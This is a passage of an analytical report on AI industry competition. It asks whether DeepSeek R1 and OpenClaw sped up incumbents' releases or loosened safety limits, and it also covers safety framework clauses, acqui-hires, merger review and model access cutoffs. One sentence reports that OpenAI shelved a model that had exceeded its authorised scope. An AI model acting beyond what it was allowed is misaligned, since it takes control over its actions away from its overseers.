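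Altman responded the same day. In a post reproduced by Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025), he called R1 impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases", meaning OpenAI would bring them forward. TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'* includes his next remark, that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap. He didn't name the releases, but BGR guessed in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled.

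### Whether R1 brought releases forward

| Product | Release in 2025 | What the developer had said or done before R1 | Evidence that R1 hastened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Update on 21 January | Released the first version on 19 December | None |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 31 January | Promised it in December for about the end of January | Very weak |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | Gave no public date | Some |
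| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | Gave no public date | Weak |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Gave no public date | Weak |
| OpenAI's full o3 | 16 April | Promised it in December for shortly after o3-mini | None; it came later than promised |

OpenAI had planned to release o3-mini before R1 came out. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised the model and would ship it in about a couple of weeks, and it shipped exactly two weeks later. This release is the easiest to mistake for a response because it came eleven days after R1 and four days after Altman's 27 January post.

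Deep research, an agent that browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a report, is a better candidate. OpenAI could not have built it in the 13 days after R1 came out, so R1 can at most have shortened the last stage before launch. OpenAI also had another reason to hurry, because Google had released a similar product, also called Deep Research, on 11 December.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode. Anthropic had needed an answer to OpenAI's reasoning models since OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, so it would probably have released a reasoning model in early 2025 even without R1. Contrary to his promise, Altman said in February that OpenAI would fold the full o3 into a later model instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision in April.

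Incumbents launched several products in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, which was not unusual for them. In December 2024, OpenAI had released the full o1, and Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash, Deep Research and the first Flash Thinking model. However, DeepSeek had previewed an early version of R1 on 20 November, so the incumbents may have begun to respond before January. If they did, an investigator who took 20 January as the start would mistake part of their response for something they had already planned.

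### Price, openness, testing time and autonomy

**Price.** OpenAI charged $4.40 for a million tokens of o3-mini's output, 63 per cent less than for o1-mini, launched four and a half months earlier. If prices had fallen at the rate Amodei gave for costs, the drop over that time would have been about 41 per cent. The difference is a rough upper limit on R1's effect, which was probably smaller because OpenAI had already presented o3-mini as a cheap model in December. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for its predecessor.

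Free access changed more clearly. On 23 January, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. OpenAI had previously reserved its reasoning models for paying customers, and DeepSeek was offering R1 free in its own app.

R1 showed users its full reasoning, while OpenAI showed only a summary. On 31 January Altman said that OpenAI would reveal more, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. Six days later OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning. This is the strongest evidence that an entrant changed what an incumbent did, because OpenAI named R1 as the cause and then acted.

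In the same question-and-answer session, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. OpenAI announced in March that it would release an open-weight model, and released two in August, its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1 probably contributed to that decision, but Meta had been giving away capable models since 2023. In July, OpenAI postponed the release to run more safety tests, so it had not given up caution to respond.

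Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of how much it had mattered as a competitor, whether or not its weights were public. If he is right, R1 would have put nearly as much pressure on Anthropic if its weights had been closed.

Outside testers had finished their work on o3-mini before R1 appeared, so R1 can't have shortened it. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February but didn't publish the tool's safety report until 25 February, when it gave more customers access. The delay is consistent with a hurried launch but doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped any tests.

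In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Much of that change may have happened before R1. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a technical reason for relying more on automated tests: progress in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so testing had to keep up.

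**Autonomy.** On 23 January OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used websites for its customers. Bloomberg had reported in November that OpenAI planned to launch it in January. Operator asked for confirmation before significant actions such as purchases. In February Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked permission before changing files or running most commands. R1 was not an agent, and nothing suggests that it led either company to remove an approval step.

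### Personal agents after OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a better test of influence on autonomy because the agent could run continuously and act without approval. The incumbents already had some of its features. ChatGPT had offered scheduled tasks since January 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could operate websites from that July. Meta had announced its purchase of Manus in December 2025.

| Incumbent | Later release | Time since the end of January 2026 |
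|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Let users message a running Claude Code session from Telegram and Discord, in March | Less than two months |
| Meta | The personal agent Muse, on 8 September | Just over seven months |
| OpenAI | The agent Dots, announced about three weeks after Muse | About eight months |

Anthropic's feature worked much like OpenClaw and followed it quickly, which makes influence plausible. It was also a small addition to an existing product, which a company can make in weeks. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's author in February, so it evidently valued his work, but the hiring doesn't show that OpenAI would have released Dots later without OpenClaw.

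Muse is the weakest of the three as evidence of OpenClaw's influence. The success of the start-up Instinct reportedly prompted Muse's release. OpenClaw may have helped create the demand that Instinct served, but that would be an indirect effect, and Instinct could have found customers without OpenClaw.

The spread of these products also doesn't show that incumbents copied OpenClaw's permissions, since an agent can run all night and still need approval before it sends money. To show that OpenClaw had weakened a restraint, an investigator would need to find an approval step that an incumbent required before January 2026 and removed afterwards because of OpenClaw.

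### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

A company can also set out in its safety policy how it will respond to a rival. An entrant might then loosen an incumbent's restraint without winning any customers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, commits the company to safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates a new route. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

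The clause applies if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

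If a rival released a hacking-capable model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards against hacking, but not those against biological weapons. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and asked for comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In a hypothetical example of one danger, five developers each block 99 per cent of attempts at misuse, and a sixth releases a model that blocks only half. Attackers now prefer the sixth model, so each of the other five can argue that it would add little harm by blocking only 60 per cent. If all five do so, their safeguards are still stronger than the sixth's, but attackers have six weakly protected models to choose from, and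 fixing the sixth no longer solves the problem.

A rival can also affect OpenAI's decisions through OpenAI's internal safety group, which considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgment, so outsiders might not notice if a rival's release had changed the outcome.

The clause has only an indirect effect on autonomy. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research, not as a tracked area with required safeguards. But its examples of safeguards against a misbehaving model include human oversight and restricted permissions, so relaxing the requirements in a tracked area could let an agent act more freely.

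Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 resembles the situation the clause describes. OpenAI could have invoked the clause only if it counted Z.ai as a frontier developer and rated the model at High or above. There is no evidence that it did, and its other decisions that month were towards more caution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections from training to deployment, including sandboxes and monitoring. The rewrite may have changed or removed the 2025 clause, so anyone relying on it would need to check.

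### Anthropic's condition of a significant lead

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a promise about its own models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". But Anthropic warned in earlier versions that it might weaken key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

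Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise to delay depend on competitors. The promise covers only "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines these as models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI would not meet this definition by itself, because it compares progress with what would have happened without AI, while the definition uses the fastest pace of earlier years.

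| Competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Some, and strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
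| At least one that can't make such a case, or not enough evidence to tell | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the gap between the two commitments above it. One careless competitor close behind Anthropic removes the obligation to delay, even if every other developer is cautious.

Anthropic also doesn't define a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and treats anything over three months as significant. If it stopped work while its competitor continued at the usual speed, the commitment would expire after three months, whether or not the safety problem had been solved. Amodei used an example with a longer lead in the ChinaTalk interview a year earlier, suggesting that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe.

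GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

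Critics replied that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's own racing leads others to race. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. An unconditional promise to stop may let someone worse take the lead, but competitors have little reason to wait if any close competitor can void the promise.

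The clause sets a minimum, and Anthropic may do more than it requires. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), even though Google was releasing competing models.

### How much acceleration to attribute to entrants

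The public evidence suggests that R1 had a small effect on OpenAI's release dates. R1 made almost no difference to o3-mini's date. It may have brought deep research forward, but only by days or a few weeks, since the product must have been nearly finished. There is no sign that OpenAI released its most capable models months earlier because of R1, and the full o3 arrived well after the date OpenAI had first suggested. R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI gave away and how much of its models' reasoning it revealed.

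Release dates can't capture every effect. R1 may have led incumbents to move staff, change research priorities or plan for a smaller lead, which could affect the pace of development a year or more later. Altman said after R1 that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years. Internal budgets and research plans would show whether the company acted on that belief.

The evidence suggests that OpenClaw influenced the kind of agent that incumbents sold, perhaps within two months for small features, but it does not show a measurable change in how much those agents could do without approval. Instinct's reported effect on Meta is still the closest case to an entrant weakening a restraint on autonomy, but it depends on anonymous accounts that Meta denies. An incumbent that blames an entrant for its own decision to loosen limits should therefore have to produce the plans it made before the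 entrant appeared.

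## Judging purchases and hirings of disruptive start-ups

An incumbent can respond to a disruptive start-up by buying it or by hiring the people who built it. When H&R Block tried to buy TaxACT, the Department of Justice feared that TaxACT would stop holding prices down. Buying an AI start-up may have the same effect, but it can also make the start-up more cautious or bring its founders' appetite for risk into a company with far more customers.

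| Effect of the purchase | Signs | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the product | Sales or updates stop; users have to go elsewhere | Within a year |
| Gives the start-up the buyer's incentives | Its agent asks for approval more often; its releases wait for the buyer's tests | At its first major release under the new owner, often 6 to 18 months later |
| Brings the start-up's appetite for risk into the buyer | Its founders run the buyer's agent products; the buyer's own agents lose approval steps or get shorter tests | At the buyer's next agent releases, from about four months to two years later |

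The periods are approximate, and one deal can have several effects. A buyer may close the start-up's app and have the same engineers build a bolder one. A product can also suffer because a supplier objects to the new owner. For example, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it would stop giving Cursor access to its models.

The incentive test helps predict whether the buyer will be more careful. In the earlier worked example, the start-up would release a dangerous agent, but the incumbent held back because it expected to pay $3bn for the harm. The test therefore predicts that the incumbent would shelve the agent if it bought the start-up. But if the incumbent could sell the agent to fifty times as many customers and earn $5bn instead of the start-up's $100m, it would release it. A disaster might then be much larger, but the incumbent still couldn't lose more than it owns. Its exposure would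 also stay low if it kept the start-up as a separate subsidiary and courts couldn't reach the parent's assets.

### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

The best evidence that companies buy rivals to close them comes from medicine. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use the title phrase for purchases an incumbent makes solely to end an innovative project and prevent future competition.

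The buyer's motive is to protect the profits of a drug it already sells. Suppose, with invented figures, that an incumbent earns $100m from its drug. A start-up could finish a competing drug for $30m and earn $60m from it, which would reduce the incumbent's earnings to $60m. If the incumbent owned both drugs, it would earn $120m, only $20m more than it earns now, so it wouldn't spend $30m to finish the second one. But it would pay up to $40m for the start-up to avoid losing that amount to a new competitor. The start-up's owners expect a profit of $30m if they carry on alone, so both sides gain if the incumbent buys the start-up for between $30m and $40m and ends the project.

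In an early draft, Cunningham and colleagues tracked the development of more than 35,000 drug projects. They compared acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products to acquired projects that didn't. They found that buyers' development rate was 23.4 per cent lower for the overlapping projects. Both groups had new owners, so the ordinary disruption of a takeover can't easily explain the difference. The researchers also rejected the explanation that buyers were simply selecting the best projects. The effect was concentrated where the buyer faced little present or future competition.

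If buyers would otherwise have developed overlapping and non-overlapping projects at the same rate, the shortfall means that they killed nearly a quarter of the overlapping ones. Most purchases involved no overlap, so the estimated share of all acquisitions in which the buyer killed the project is lower, at 5.3 to 7.4 per cent, or about 50 a year. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a disproportionate number of these deals were just below the size that brings antitrust scrutiny.

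That share doesn't apply to AI. The owner of a drug patent can stop everyone else from making the drug, but an AI start-up's main asset is often its staff, who can leave the buyer and start again. Closing an AI product is also weaker evidence that the buyer wanted to eliminate it. When a drug company abandons a project, usually nothing replaces it, whereas an AI company may close a start-up's app because it wants the engineers to build the same thing under its own name.

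An AI company could hire people to keep them away from its rivals. Mark Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, has raised this concern, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. An investigator should therefore check what happens to the people as well as the product. If the engineers are building agents for the company a year later, it probably wanted their work. If they are on unrelated projects and would forfeit large payments by leaving, it becomes more likely that the company hired them to keep them from rivals.

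### How an acqui-hire works

An acqui-hire used to be a way to rescue the engineers of a failed start-up. In the newer form, as Mondaq explains, the larger company hires the founders and core team without formally buying the start-up. It also pays for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, which the start-up can still use and license to others. The fee can be large enough to repay the start-up's investors. The remaining company has the technology but few of the people who developed it, and Torys (2026) describes many such companies as hollowed out.

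Companies have to notify the American antitrust agencies before they complete a large merger, which in 2026 generally means one worth more than $133.9m. But the American Action Forum notes that this duty covers only purchases of voting shares or assets. Mondaq explains that companies often conclude that hiring people and buying a non-exclusive licence involves neither. A $2bn acqui-hire may therefore go unreported, even though a company that buys a $150m start-up outright has to file and wait.

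A deal can be illegal even if the companies didn't have to report it. Meador made this point in Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) and warned against "creative deal structures". The Clayton Act, the main American merger law, prohibits purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. It remains unsettled whether a hired team is an asset under the Act. According to the National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, the legal scholar David Wong argues that it can be, because the people are often what made the start-up valuable.

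One objection to Wong's argument is that nobody owns a team, since its members can resign the next day. Engineers also benefit when large companies compete to hire them. The argument is weak for a single recruit, but stronger when nearly everyone moves at once and the buyer also pays the start-up for a licence, because the start-up has then sold something even if the contract doesn't call it a sale.

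### Microsoft and Inflection

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given the clearest official answer on how to judge the hiring of a start-up's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, which made Pi, a chatbot meant to be a friendly companion, including two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports that Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft increased Inflection's credit line too, and promised it technical help from its former staff.

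The CMA decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is a set of business activities and need not be a whole company. A group of employees and their know-how can qualify if the buyer can use them to continue the activity. The deal met that test because Inflection's team continued its consumer AI plans at Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team might be enough even if the buyer acquired nothing else.

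The companies also needed a combined share of at least 25 per cent of a market. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, which put Microsoft and Inflection above 25 per cent of UK visits to chatbots, although Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points.

In September 2024 the CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Inflection put little pressure on its competitors. Its chatbot, Pi, had few British users and had not managed to win and keep more. Rivals weren't worried by Pi's emotional intelligence, and could have copied its features if customers had started to value them. Inflection had prominent founders and an unusual product, but on this evidence it hadn't changed what other firms did. An investigator can likewise ask whether a suspected maverick is winning and keeping users, whether its rivals are worried by it, and whether they could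 copy its features.

Signs of what would happen to Pi appeared quickly. Inflection appointed a new chief executive on the day Microsoft announced the hirings and shifted its attention to business customers. Five months later, it said it would limit how many messages people could send to Pi.

### The American agencies in 2026

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) that the agency was starting to examine whether companies used acqui-hires to avoid merger review. In February several senators called the deals "de facto mergers" in a letter to the FTC and the Department of Justice. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that by June the FTC had become better at identifying acqui-hires before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. Finding these deals early matters because they are hard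 to undo, as Meta's slow separation from Manus showed.

The Department of Justice has since begun looking into whether Nvidia designed its arrangement with the chip company Groq to avoid review, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in September in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives in a deal worth $20bn.

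New rules are further off. The FTC introduced a more demanding notification form in 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026, and the FTC has appealed. Both agencies have also asked for public comments that could lead to another form, and Mondaq notes that their request mentions acqui-hires.

### The deals compared

Companies often keep the terms of acqui-hires confidential, so most of the prices in the table are press estimates.

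| Deal | Price and status | Form | Fate of the product | Change in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | Reportedly about $330m; completed | Amazon hired key executives and licensed technology | Adept continued with a much smaller team | Amazon previewed a browser agent, Nova Act, nine months later |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | Reportedly about $2.7bn; completed | Google hired both founders and licensed technology | The chatbots stayed online | None apparent; the product was a chatbot |
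| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | Reportedly $2.4bn; completed | Google hired the chief executive, a co-founder and researchers, and licensed technology | It stayed with Windsurf | Google launched Antigravity, a platform for coding agents, four months later |
| Cognition and Windsurf, 2025 | Undisclosed; completed | Cognition bought the rest of the company | Cognition continued to sell it | Uncertain; Cognition already sold an autonomous coding agent, Devin |
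| OpenAI and OpenClaw's author, 2026 | Undisclosed; he has joined | OpenAI hired one person and sponsors the project | It remains open source | Commands still run without approval by default |
| Meta and Moltbook, 2026 | Undisclosed; completed | Meta bought the forum | Meta owns it | None shown; it is a forum for agents |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face, 2026 | $12.93bn; agreed but not completed | Nvidia would buy the company | Nvidia promises to keep it open | None so far; it hosts models |

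Windsurf shows why looking at one buyer alone can mislead. Google hired its leaders and Cognition bought the product, so both the team and the product survived, but customers lost an independent supplier of coding agents. Amazon's Nova Act and Google's Antigravity don't prove that the recruits made either company more willing to take risks, because both had reasons to build agents anyway. It would be better evidence if the new staff had removed an approval step that the buyer's agents required before the deal.

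Developers who want to give their models away depend on Hugging Face, though it is not a maverick itself. Nvidia says the site has more than 3 million models and promises to keep it open to all developers and makes of chip. Nvidia has a commercial reason to spread open-weight models, since people need chips to run them. For a limit on autonomy, the main risk of Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face is therefore that it would give less careful developers a richer distributor. On competition, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says officials are asking whether Nvidia could use the site to harm its rivals.

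Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive who championed open models, resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has promised to keep supporting open models. He can't guarantee what a future owner will do. An authority that relies on a buyer's promises should make them legally binding, because the person who made them may leave before the deal closes.

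### Whether hiring OpenClaw's author removed a maverick

OpenAI had no company to buy when it hired Peter Steinberger, the developer of OpenClaw. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported on 15 February that Sam Altman said OpenClaw would move to a foundation and OpenAI would continue to support it. OpenClaw was not a maverick, because it broke no common limit, but it could have become one, either as a project or as the start of a company.

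The project survived, and its default permissions are as loose as before, so the maintainers have not adopted a large company's caution on that point.

It is harder to judge whether OpenClaw would have become an independent company. Steinberger wrote on his blog, steipete, that he could see it becoming "a huge company" but didn't want to build one, having already spent 13 years on another. He wrote this while announcing his new job, so he had a reason to make the choice sound easy. However, Fortune (2026) reports that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the project and that Mark Zuckerberg had approached him personally. If OpenAI hadn't hired him, he would quite possibly have gone to Meta. In that case, the hiring would have harmed competition very little, since he would not have led an independent competitor either way.

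The CMA's reasoning about Inflection supports the same conclusion. Microsoft hired nearly everyone who could continue Inflection's work, whereas OpenAI gained one programmer and his ideas while other people continued OpenClaw outside the company. A regulator would struggle to argue that OpenAI had taken over OpenClaw as a business.

OpenAI could still influence OpenClaw through funding. Steinberger wrote that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project when he joined, and a foundation with one large sponsor may become dependent on it. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) announced a second corporate sponsor in September, which reduces that risk. An investigator should find out how many maintainers OpenAI pays, who chooses the foundation's board, and whether the software still works as well with competitors' models as with OpenAI's.

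Steinberger may also have made OpenAI bolder. Altman expected Steinberger's work to become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*, and the company announced its agent Dots about seven months later. To establish his influence, an investigator would have to compare Dots's default permissions with those of OpenAI's earlier agents. During the same period, OpenAI paused training and shelved a model that had exceeded its authorised scope, so his arrival did not make the company less cautious in every respect.

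On this evidence, OpenAI probably hired a potential founder without removing a maverick.

### When a purchase could make AI safer

A purchase can protect outsiders if the buyer stops a start-up from releasing something dangerous. In the worked example, an incumbent that bought the start-up and shelved its agent would prevent $5bn of expected harm, even if it only wanted to protect its own sales.

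Buying a start-up to prevent the release of its agent works only if the purchase keeps the agent off the market. If the code is public, or the founders can leave and rebuild it, the purchase only delays the release. Other start-ups may also have the same idea. If five start-ups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing the agent, the probability that at least one does so is 67 per cent, and buying one of them reduces it only to 59 per cent. High prices would also encourage people to found dangerous start-ups in the hope of selling them.

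Merger law leaves little room for a safety defence. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a merger which may substantially lessen competition is not saved by "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". Companies can argue that a merger makes them more efficient, but the benefits have to reach customers. A court could count a safer agent as a better product if its buyers valued the safety. It would find it much harder to count the benefit to a stranger whose website the agent would otherwise have damaged. British ministers can intervene in mergers on public-interest grounds such as national security, which might cover an agent that is good at hacking but not one that causes ordinary accidents.

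This narrow approach has an advantage because any incumbent can claim that the rival it wants to buy is dangerous. American officials are already suspicious of such claims. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

The companies don't need a safety defence if the start-up has little influence, since an authority will probably clear the deal anyway, as the CMA did with Inflection. They need one when the start-up is a maverick, but a safety regulator can usually do better than allowing the deal by restricting the dangerous agent directly. The restriction would apply to every developer, and the start-up could continue to compete with its other products. If no regulator has that power and the danger is imminent, the case for allowing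 a purchase is strongest when the buyer takes only the dangerous product, accepts outside checks on how it uses that product, and leaves the rest of the start-up independent.

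## Judging access cutoffs

An incumbent that doesn't buy a disruptive start-up may still be able to stop supplying it, because many agent companies rent their model from a larger developer that also sells its own agent. In an access cutoff, a provider refuses or withdraws access to its models for a particular customer, tool or country. The cutoff may protect the public from a careless customer or protect the provider from a competitor, and the provider has an obvious reason to emphasize protecting the public.

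### How a provider can limit someone else's agent

An agent on a hosted model sends a request to the provider's computers at every step. This gives the provider several ways to limit the agent.

| Measure | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | Can forbid unattended payments, for example, but only work if the provider notices breaches |
| Price | Makes long unattended runs expensive, so users shorten them |
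| Rate limit | An agent that needs 20 model calls a minute and gets 5 takes four times as long |
| Refusal | Stops the agent until its user finds another model |

Only the terms of use directly govern what an agent may do without approval. A user who loses access can switch to a weaker model and keep the agent's permissions the same. If the new model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time instead of 99, the agent will finish about 74 per cent of its ten-step jobs instead of 90. It will make more mistakes but ask permission no more often, so a cutoff can make an agent less useful without making it safer.

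None of these measures works against a model that people have downloaded, because they can run it without sending requests to the developer. The developer can sue a user for breach of the licence, if it can find them, or keep its next model closed. A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse a customer, but the customer can go to another host or buy a machine to run the model.

### Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025

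Windsurf's coding tool competed with Anthropic's Claude Code but also offered Anthropic's models. Days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3bn, Anthropic withdrew almost all of the start-up's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf got less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity. The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Windsurf also had no direct access to Claude 4 at launch, while three other coding tools, including Cursor, seemed to have it.

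Windsurf's access to Claude depended on who was expected to own the company, not on what its agent could do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power, but he didn't claim that Windsurf's agent was dangerous. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone knew. OpenAI never completed the purchase. When Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf in July, it announced that users would have full access to Claude again.

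### Chinese-owned firms and distillation

Anthropic already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the Chinese state can compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. It also gives a partly commercial reason, that the companies could use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American firms.

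Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that an Anthropic executive put the revenue lost to the ban in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". According to The Decoder, the ban also covered companies that reached Claude through a cloud service, and the executive expected competitors to pick up some of the business.

A developer can use a rival's model to improve its own through distillation, which means training a model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models this way. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing so in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about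 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also generate, so such accounts could escape notice. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic uses the issue to argue for export controls. The figures also don't show that distillation explains Chinese progress in general. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1 per cent, to DeepSeek.

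Critics object to hearing this complaint from companies that trained their models on other people's writing without asking. That is a fair point about ownership, but it doesn't address the safety concern that a copied ability may lack the original's safeguards. A cutoff can't undo copying that has already happened, and if the copier publishes its model's weights, anyone can get the ability.

### Claude subscriptions and OpenClaw, April 2026

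On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw, and said it would extend the rule to all outside agent frameworks. This was a price rise, since people could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid by usage. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for such heavy use. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimated that one agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. The most expensive plan then cost $200 a month.

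That estimate can't be typical, because in the same article the list price is just over five times what heavy users paid. List prices also include a profit, so they overstate what Anthropic lost. But the cost problem was real, and VentureBeat (2026) likewise found that a $20 plan could run agents that would otherwise have cost hundreds of dollars.

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's author, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed tool and then locking out open source. His suspicion was reasonable, because he had announced his move to OpenAI seven weeks earlier and Claude Code stayed within the flat-rate plans. He and an investor tried to negotiate and say they won a one-week delay.

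Anthropic then softened its position. In May it planned to readmit outside tools under a capped monthly credit, but it paused that plan on 15 June. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), third-party apps still drew on subscribers' ordinary limits on that date, so the April restriction seems to have lasted less than eleven weeks. The restriction determined who paid for long unattended runs but did not limit what an agent could do during one.

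### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February, agreed in June to buy the coding tool Cursor for $60bn in shares. It wanted a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies were already training a model together. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and would give it no new models, including Astra, before then.

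OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites the record of Musk's companies to justify the cutoff. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms through distillation. OpenAI added that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra. Its contract let it cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands, so it would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

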